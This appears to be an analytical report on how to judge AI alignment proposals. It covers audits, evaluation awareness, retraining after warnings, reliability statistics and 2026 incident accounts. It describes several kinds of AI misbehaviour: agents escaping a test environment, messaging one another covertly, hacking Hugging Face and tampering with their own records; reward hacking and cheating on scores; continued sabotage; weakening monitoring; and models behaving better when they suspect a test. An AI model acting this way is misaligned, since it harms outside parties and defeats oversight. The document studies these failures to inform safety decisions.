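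This study compared methods directly, using the same model, tests and training budget for each fault. But most of the methods were variants of a few fine-tuning techniques, and the study did not compare debate, training on a constitution, and staged temptations with one another.

### Weaker supervisors and hidden faults

An agent can test whether its fix worked for each of the ten faults. With more advanced systems, though, people may have to supervise work they can't reliably judge. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues imitated this situation by replacing the human supervisor with a weak model. AI agents then looked for ways to train a stronger model using only the weak model's supervision.

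The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor and 1 if it does as well as a model trained on the correct answers. For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time and training on correct answers would give 80%, a result of 70% recovers half the gap. Anthropic reports that nine agents recovered 0.97 of the gap on a set of chat data after 800 combined hours of research, at a cost of about $18,000. They started from a baseline that people had tuned and beat it comfortably.

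The researchers in this experiment needed the correct answers to calculate the score, and without the score nobody could have told which ideas were working. A company supervising a system whose work its staff can't judge would have no such answers. The experiment shows that a weak supervisor's judgements can be enough to train a much better model, but not that people could recognise the right training method without an answer key.

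An answer key can also mislead. In the ten-fault study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model hoping for a lucky score, and none of these became a reported result. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* gives a less reassuring account of three runs at the organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy output, and researchers who read the logs often got the wrong impression. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly, and it was hard to predict when. At other times they raised the score honestly but missed the point of the task.

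In some stand-in studies, researchers instead test detection by giving a model a hidden objective and seeing whether auditors can find it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* draws on a trial of this kind, in which several independent methods revealed important facts about a model that ordinary behavioural testing did not readily show. One was dictionary learning, which breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. Another was prompting the model to speak as someone other than its usual assistant character. Anthropic describes the trial's conditions as relatively favourable.

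In studies with planted faults, researchers know the right answer, so they can measure how often auditors miss the fault. A board needs that rate to work out a likelihood ratio for a clean audit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors miss a planted objective 20% of the time and never report one that isn't there. A clean audit then multiplies the odds that the model has no such objective by 1/0.2 = 5. An objective that arose by accident in a more capable model might be harder to find. If auditors missed it 80% of the time, a clean audit would multiply the odds by only 1.25.

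### From a stand-in to the real system

A stand-in result carries over only if the fault has the same cause in both systems. A two-billion-parameter model may give in to a user because it knows the facts poorly. A far more capable model that does the same probably knows the facts but has learned that people reward agreement. A method that fixes the small model by teaching it the facts better might do nothing for the larger one. This worry is stronger for planted faults, because the researchers chose the cause.

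The method also has to keep working as models grow. The tests on models up to 4.7 times larger are encouraging, but those models had at most 14 billion parameters. In a further experiment, the agents spent a week on each of two bigger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten faults together. This is useful additional evidence, but even the 72-billion-parameter model is far from a system that could take over.

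In the trial closest to the real case, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples and came close to the released version's safety score. The result is less impressive as a test of aligning a much stronger successor, because Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it trained. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, and the Opus version scored 158. Sonnet 5 was also directly trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was not the independent check it had been for the small models. In addition, the early Opus version had already received some training with alignment-relevant data.

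The improvement must also persist through later training, such as long reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks, which can reward bad habits. The ten-fault study did not test this, but a board could ask for the test now, since it only requires training an existing system further.

Finally, agents can work on a dangerous fault only if somebody has thought to measure it. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults are too new, or too minor in weak models, to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. They also worry that some faults may show up only over days of work, which would limit how many ideas agents could try. Their own agents could try hundreds because each took half an hour. Feedback on capability is easier to get, so capability could improve faster than alignment.

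### Auditing a model before release

Developers can test a trained model directly, and they publish the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through Anthropic's card for its latest models. The alignment tests cover reward hacking during training, impossible tasks, behaviour in pilot use, attempts to escape a test environment, and honesty. They also include an automated behavioural audit, in which other AI models probe the new ones, and an inspection of the models' internal activity.

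Most of the published findings are rankings. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but worse than recent Opus and Mythos models. In June 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview, and ahead of every other earlier Claude model. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Inspection of its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. Researchers might not have been able to distinguish this from carelessness by observing behaviour alone, and the two problems need different fixes.

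A good ranking does not guarantee good conduct in a setting the audit didn't cover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in an outside test of its hacking ability, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing recent incidents as the reason for its greater uncertainty.

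A better-behaved model can also be more dangerous. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the card for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but can do ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as high. A board should therefore compare how fast misbehaviour is falling with how fast the possible damage is rising.

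The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) placed models in scenarios where they acted as research agents inside AI companies, and tested whether they would continue attempts at sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. The institute advises caution in interpreting the results because the tests cover few kinds of misbehaviour and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

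Even if a model does nothing wrong in n independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. So after 300 clean trials the rate could still be 1%, which would mean thousands of incidents over hundreds of thousands of tasks. UK AISI also notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success. For such a model, a low rate in tests wouldn't mean a low rate elsewhere, however many trials the evaluators ran.

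Some outside checks are much less thorough than others. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning using only the company's internal report. They call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find flaws in its reasoning, but they can't discover a fault that the company's own tests missed.

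### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, now affects most of these results. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often tell, and may then give the answers evaluators expect. Models sometimes mention their suspicion in their written reasoning, but counting these mentions underestimates evaluation awareness because sometimes only a model's internal activity reveals it.

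Anthropic therefore has an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity check each transcript of an automated audit for signs that the model is treating the situation as a test. A judge then gives a score from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that this awareness is connected to a concrete choice the model made. In the latest system card, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The forum writer cheema (2026) reports these figures in a critique, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that the card gives little idea of what difference the awareness made. A high score does not show whether the model behaved better or worse because of the awareness, or by how much.

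In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another forum writer, peralice (2026), measured the effect for one kind of cheating. The task offered a tempting illegitimate shortcut, which Fable 5.2 took in 34% of runs. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. When a line at the start of the prompt mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

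Fable 5.2 looks like a clear improvement, since it cheated less than its predecessor under both conditions. But it may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the added line as well. Suppose it did so in 40% of them, and that suspecting a test had the same effect as being told. If u is its rate of cheating when it suspects nothing, then

0.34 = 0.4 × 0.07 + 0.6 × u

which gives u = 0.52. On that assumption the new model would cheat about as often as the old one whenever it thought the task was real, and nearly all the apparent progress would come from recognising tests. The 40% is invented, and the experiment was small. It covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Still, a board that saw only the fall from 57% to 34% could not tell which explanation was right.

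Professional evaluators have had the same disagreement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI differ on whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. A board has some reason to use the training again if it caused the improvement, but the scores are little evidence about the training if the models only got better at spotting tests.

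Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model thinks the situation isn't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the hacking test. It frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, whether or not the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

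The arithmetic supports this advice. Suppose a safe model would attack a bystander in 1% of simulated runs and an unsafe one in 10%, because the unsafe one usually recognises the simulation and behaves well. A run without an attack has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 in favour of safety, which would raise a 50% probability that the model is safe to only about 52%. A run with an attack has a ratio of 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, which would lower the same 50% to about 9%. So evaluation awareness weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones.

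An audit's good results would carry over to a more capable model only if that model behaved the same whether or not it thought the consequences were real. Anthropic asks for this consistency in Claude's constitution, and experiments like peralice's can check it, as long as the model doesn't recognise both versions as tests. The dangerous behaviour would also have to be common enough to appear in the number of runs the auditors can do, and the difference between the two models would have to be small. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) counts experience with earlier models as evidence that later ones are safe, but lists as limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

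Auditors may also lose some of their ways of checking models. One way to learn why a model did something is to read its written reasoning, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

### Several checks, and retraining after a warning

If neither theory nor any single test is reliable, a developer could combine many tests and keep correcting the model until it passes, as *Putting up Bumpers* proposes. The developer fine-tunes a model as usual and audits it several times during training, using methods that are as independent of one another as possible. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training, changes something and tries again. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model and retrains it if there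 is a serious warning.

The plan rests on the hypotheses that the process will probably reach a model with no warning signs after a fairly small number of attempts, and that a model which gets that far is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic thinks that about six well-made checks should be enough for systems around the level of a human expert. In an early example, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found reward hacking in coding tasks, and adjustments to the fine-tuning reduced it but did not eliminate it.

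Using several checks together helps much more if their failures are independent. Suppose each of six checks catches 60% of dangerously misaligned models. If the checks are independent, a misaligned model passes all six with probability 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. Now suppose that one misaligned model in ten has a trait that defeats every check, such as a reliable ability to recognise tests. The chance of passing all six rises to more than 10%, and adding a seventh check with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

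The main objection, which Anthropic accepts, is that retraining may produce a model that passes the checks without being safe. Each time developers see a warning, change the training and try again, they select to some degree for models that pass the checks. If a model passes only after many rounds, the developers may have removed the warning signs but not the misalignment.

How serious this is depends on what happens between attempts. Let p be the chance that an attempt produces an aligned model, let q be the chance that a misaligned model passes every check, and suppose an aligned model always passes. The chance that a model which passes is nevertheless misaligned is

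(1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p at 50% and q at 5%, this is about 5%. The formula does not include the number of earlier failures, so if each attempt were a fresh draw with the same known p and q, a model that passed on the tenth attempt would be as trustworthy as one that passed on the first.

In practice, nobody knows p in advance, and nine failures in a row suggest that it is low. If p is really 10%, the chance that the model which finally passes is misaligned rises to 31%. Developers also change the training in response to what the checks found, so each attempt isn't a fresh draw. If those changes mostly hide symptoms, q goes up. With q at 30% and p back at 50%, the chance that the passing model is misaligned is 23%. With q at 30% and p at 10%, it is 73%.

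Anthropic considers it plausible that, with excellent versions of all the checks it has in mind, developers could go through thousands of rounds of testing and retraining without much harm. With only two or three checks and some bad luck, it thinks a handful of rounds could be too many. A partial remedy is to keep a good test out of the loop and use it only at the end, as the ten-fault study did with Petri for its small models. If the model fails that test and the developers retrain it in response, the test becomes part of the loop and can no longer serve as a separate final check.

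Anthropic suggests testing the checks by having a separate team that knows all of them try to produce a deliberately misaligned stand-in model that passes. If the team succeeds, the checks need improvement, but failure is only indirect evidence of safety, because there are far more possible misaligned models than any team can try. The plan is also limited because Anthropic expects both hypotheses to start failing once systems are substantially better than people at reasoning about AI safety. It hopes that earlier systems will be doing much of the safety research by then.

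A proposal that relies on bumpers should therefore come with a stopping rule. The developers could state in advance how many failed attempts they will accept before changing the approach, which test they will hold back, and who decides whether an ambiguous result counts as a warning. *Putting up Bumpers* allows for changing plans after repeated failures of the same kind, but it does not specify how many failures.

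### Using experiments to choose between proposals

Most published results compare a method with doing nothing, or a new model with the previous one. Neither comparison helps much in judging which of two proposals is better. When one Claude model scores higher than its predecessor, for example, the cause could be the alignment training, other training data or greater ability, and a company with a different starting model might not get the same result.

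Rankings can also depend on the test. In an extra experiment, Chen and colleagues let agents submit only methods that a judge considered novel. The novel methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the scores the agents were trying to raise. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy, differences that didn't appear in the original scores.

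A board choosing between two proposals could ask for a direct comparison in which each team trains the same starting model, at several sizes, with the same budget. A third party would then run tests that neither team had seen, both with and without hints that the situation was a test. Several sizes are needed because the trend as models get larger may be more informative than the result at any one size. Suppose one proposal's models misbehave in 8%, 6% and 5% of runs as they get larger, and the other's in 12%, 6% and 2%. A board that compared only the smallest models would pick the first proposal, but the second looks more promising for a larger system, provided the improvement does not come from the models recognising tests.

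A poor result at small scale might not be a reason to drop a proposal, because some approaches work only with capable models or capable judges. In the experiment described earlier, debate helped human judges but mostly did not help weaker AI judges, so a trial run entirely on small models could lead researchers to reject debate unfairly. The developers should state in advance how large a model they expect the method to need. If the method fails at that size, it will be much harder for them to explain the failure away.

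## The record of deployed systems

A model in use meets situations that researchers did not invent for a test, which makes a good operating record attractive evidence for a board. But a system would have to run without trouble for a long time before its record justified relying on it.

### How many clean trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it gets through n tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is unlikely, so seeing one is a reason to reject large values of p. The usual standard is to reject any value that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

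(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, which is already used for audits, a developer needs 3/0.001 = 3,000 tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 0.1% of tasks. If the system fails one task, the requirement rises to about 4,700. For a target of one failure in a million, the developer needs three million tasks without a failure.

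*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean test result should change someone's mind. For example, a clean result on a benchmark of 520 prompts favours a misbehaviour rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a likelihood ratio of about 14, which should raise a board's confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 93%. When the choice is between 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3, and the board's confidence should rise from 50% to 56%. Kaur reviewed eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

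For failures too rare to show up in tests, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes giving each test query a continuous risk score and extrapolating how high the scores will go among many more queries. This needs far fewer trials, but its accuracy depends on how closely the test queries match the real ones.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers met this problem decades ago in software that controls aircraft, where a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails, so testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies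 at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

Fixing faults as they appear removes the frequent ones first and leaves the rare ones, so it does not solve this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six fixes. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

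Butler and Finelli found that very long tests could be practical for systems that receive inputs slowly and that testers can run much faster than real time. Computers have since become much cheaper, which makes such tests more practical. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that testers must then ask whether they can trust the simulation and its way of deciding which outputs are correct. AI developers likewise worry about whether they can trust test results when a model recognises that it is being tested.

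The same two researchers had earlier asked what a period without failures promises about the next one. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), they imagine an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for at least a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 91% chance of another 100, a 50% chance of another 1,000, and a 9% chance of another 10,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more clean hours must already have watched a billion. To conclude much more than this from a short run, the observer needs strong reasons for confidence besides the run itself.

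One such reason might be that the method used to build the system has worked before. If a method has worked in all n of its past uses, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An alignment approach that had worked for six generations of models would have a 7 in 8 chance of working for the seventh, while a rival that had worked once would have a 2 in 3 chance of working again.

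The formula seems to give a board a reason to choose the older approach, but it assumes that every use of the method is the same kind of trial. Littlewood and Strigini think this assumption is probably optimistic even for ordinary software, since nobody has a good measure of how similar two projects are. If the seventh system is much more capable than the other six, the older approach may have little or no advantage.

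Operating experience can still be very useful. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner designs have an accident on one flight in ten million, as claimed, while the other 10% have one on every hundredth flight. A passenger on a new design then faces an accident risk of about 1 in 1,000. Once a design has completed 1,000 flights safely, it is almost certainly as safe as claimed, and the risk on its next flight is only about 1 in 7 million. If the unsafe designs instead had an accident once in 100,000 flights, 99% of them would also complete their first 1,000 flights safely. A cautious early period of use therefore quickly reveals errors that cause frequent accidents, but takes much longer to reveal those that cause rare ones. This is a good argument for releasing AI systems gradually when their failures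 are survivable.

### Why AI makes this harder

AI companies can accumulate operating hours much faster than aircraft makers because they can run enormous numbers of copies. Ten million copies of a model would accumulate Butler and Finelli's ten billion hours in about six weeks. But those hours count in full only if they are independent trials of the same system in the situation that matters, and advanced AI meets none of these three conditions.

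Copies of a model share their training, so they share its flaws. A million routine conversations may cover only a few kinds of situation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that doubt about whether tests are independent can matter more as clean tests accumulate. Under cautious assumptions, confidence in the system's reliability rises at first, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. Intuitively, a system with even a small failure rate should fail at some point in a very long series of independent tests. If it never does, its failure rate may be tiny, or many of the tests may be near-repeats.

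Companies' published figures often don't provide n, the number of independent trials used in the rule of three, either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results that developers had reported as zero or nearly zero. One OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, and one from Anthropic counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each, so neither is a count of independent trials.

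Developers also replace their models within months. By November 2026 Anthropic was assessing Mythos 5.2, two versions after the Mythos 5 it had assessed in June. Each new version has to build up part of its operating record again, even if the only change is meant as an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about bug fixes, which can introduce new faults. They see no way to become confident that a fix has not done so except to run the software for a long time afterwards without trouble.

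The most serious gap is that no AI system has yet had a real chance to take over, so the record puts no limit on how often systems would try. Even if future systems had ten such chances and declined them all, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be 26%. Statistical guarantees for agents have a similar limitation. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops some of these guarantees, warns that they depend on assumptions that audits do not test, including that results carry over from test conditions to real ones.

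### The Hugging Face incident

Failures can be more informative than clean runs, and several failures occurred in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report. Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also conducted an outside investigation (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

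The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store.

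Many of the tasks were impossible. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of the 198 realised it could leave messages in the software store by writing them as folder names. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned one another work, and persuaded agents that were nearly out of budget to run experiments likely to ruin those agents' chances of passing.

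The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and could have got full marks by submitting it. But they wrongly believed that a grader would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for not using the intended flaw. Hundreds of them looked for ways to fool this imaginary grader, and some thought Hugging Face might have clues about how it worked.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet. The next day agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal credentials, then began running their own commands on the servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

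The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for the solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader. They had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined at the busiest time. These classifiers judged that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the grader and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts. The motive affects the remedy, because locking away the answers would not stop an agent trying to fool the grader.

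Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to join, and another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner from a compromised account. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some agents also tampered with records of their own actions, mostly in small experiments aimed at the automated grader.

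OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening, despite several warnings. Agents began leaving one another messages during training in May. Around 26 May, agents used a flaw in the software store to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought down the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaws it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents found another way onto the internet the next day.

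Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer checking whether its own data were affected. OpenAI discovered its own link to the break-in only on 20 July, when staff following up an alert about agents attacking its systems found stolen Hugging Face credentials. That was nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about eight weeks after the internal team had noticed the messages.

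OpenAI then searched its training records and found that it had rewarded similar conduct. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time directly, and received the reward.

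This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents remained about as common overall, but serious cases rose sharply. OpenAI believes this communication grew out of training agents to work together through an official messaging tool. In Buck's terms, the training rewarded the wrong thing, because the automatic checks could not distinguish a proper solution from a stolen one.

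This explanation is plausible, but it rests on OpenAI's account alone, since the outside investigators had agreed not to examine how training produced the behaviour. The investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

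### Other reported incidents

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and Information Age reports that the government did not hear of it until September. Later in October, ABC News reported two further cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI had no explanation that it found satisfying.

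Anthropic published its own report that month, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, an older model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

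The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Those companies train their models differently, so a board should not assume that switching to a rival's approach would avoid such incidents.

### Using incidents as evidence

A single incident can refute a claim that a set of safeguards will prevent something. In July, OpenAI's training, isolated test environment and monitoring all failed at once, which refuted any claim that together they would keep agents from attacking an outside company. The incident does not refute the same claim about the models as OpenAI's customers use them, because that use has additional safeguards.

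Incidents also show how long detection takes, which matters for any proposal that relies on catching problems and retraining. The agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face in less than a day, but OpenAI took nine days to realise that they had attacked the company. Several of the earlier warnings had reached staff, so better alarms alone would not have been enough. Somebody also had to recognise what the alarms meant and stop the test. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for.

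A failure rate is much harder to get from incidents, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident or how many incidents went unreported. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public reports of events involving AI agents. A generative AI agent itself acted in 336 of these events, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. That figure is a share of reported events, not of all agent runs or all failures. Many of the other records are demonstrations by security researchers, and the share rises to 40% when the ten websites that supplied the most records are excluded.

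Comparing companies by their number of incidents has the same problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that a more harmful system can look the same as a more widely used one. Suppose one company reports 19 incidents in 100 million tasks and another reports 5 in 10 million. The second has fewer incidents but more than twice the rate. It may also have reported fewer because it looked less hard for them. A board that judged companies by their published cases would therefore penalise the ones that investigate and disclose. The distance driven by self-driving cars can at least be measured, but according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), demonstrating a difference in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

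Even full records of the Hugging Face incident would not yield a useful rate, because the agents influenced one another. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack. Once one agent had shown that files could be read from Hugging Face's servers, the share rose above 90%. An average over the week would not describe how the agents behaved either alone or together, and it would be of little use for predicting the behavior of a future system whose agents communicated differently.

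Incidents also don't show which alternative would have done better. Nobody ran the same tasks in July with a model trained on a constitution or one trained through debate. OpenAI has since made such a comparison for some of its safeguards. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its coding product cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. That result is useful to someone choosing safeguards, but the experiments did not compare ways of training the model.

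A board could ask for that comparison by turning the incident into a test. Each team would put its model into a sealed copy of the July environment, with impossible tasks, a shared software store and messages from other agents proposing an attack. Existing tests may miss such cases. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test begins with an attacker, whereas 92 of the incidents in their registry involved no attacker. The testers would have to change the details, since later models may have read about the original incident, and include some obstacles that no agent has yet met.

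## Expert judgement

Once a board has the theory, test results and incident reports, it will usually ask experts which proposal they trust. Their answers are useful only if they can tell a good proposal from a bad one before anyone has tried it. Nobody can measure this ability directly for advanced systems, because no proposal has yet succeeded or failed on one, but researchers can measure how often experts agree.

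### How often researchers agree

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 questions. One question was what research would help when a company's defences score well in tests but new attacks still get through. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience then judged the proposals. For each question, four of them scored the three proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

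Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, overall agreement was 49%, but among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%. Researchers had strong confidence in only 65 of the 353 comparisons they made after discussion.

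To turn the judgements into a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had given scores at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 remaining pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the answers 77% of the time. A stricter method, which counts only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%.

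The 77% figure therefore describes cases where somebody saw a large difference and felt sure about it. Two serious training proposals from competent teams may well differ by less, and the researchers agreed much less on closer cases.

The highest-scoring AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, any score between about 40% and 60% is consistent with guessing. Nearly all the other models scored in that range, including some that lead on other benchmarks. The small number of pairs also makes it hard to tell whether one model is better than another.

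Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, whose proposals answered the same question. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but they most resemble a board's choice, because rival training proposals answer the same question.

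The comparison between models and people was not quite even, because only the researchers had discussed the proposals. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. Another participant calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. A board's advisers could spend weeks on a proposal, and might then agree more often.

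### What agreement can show about accuracy

Baig and colleagues did not run the proposed experiments, so their test measures whether a model shares experts' preferences. It does not measure whether the preferred proposals lead to better research. There is a simple link between agreement and accuracy, but it depends on a strong assumption. Suppose each expert picks the better of two proposals with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

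chance of agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 77% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. It also corresponds to an accuracy of about 13%, since two people who are each wrong 87% of the time agree just as often. If the experts share a mistaken assumption, their mistakes are not independent, so the formula no longer applies. A model that scored 100% on the test would have learned that assumption too.

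The researchers were also judging small experiments, on the scale of a four-month fellowship. They have seen similar experiments succeed and fail, so they can compare a new one with past results. No expert has past results to compare with for a system that could take over.

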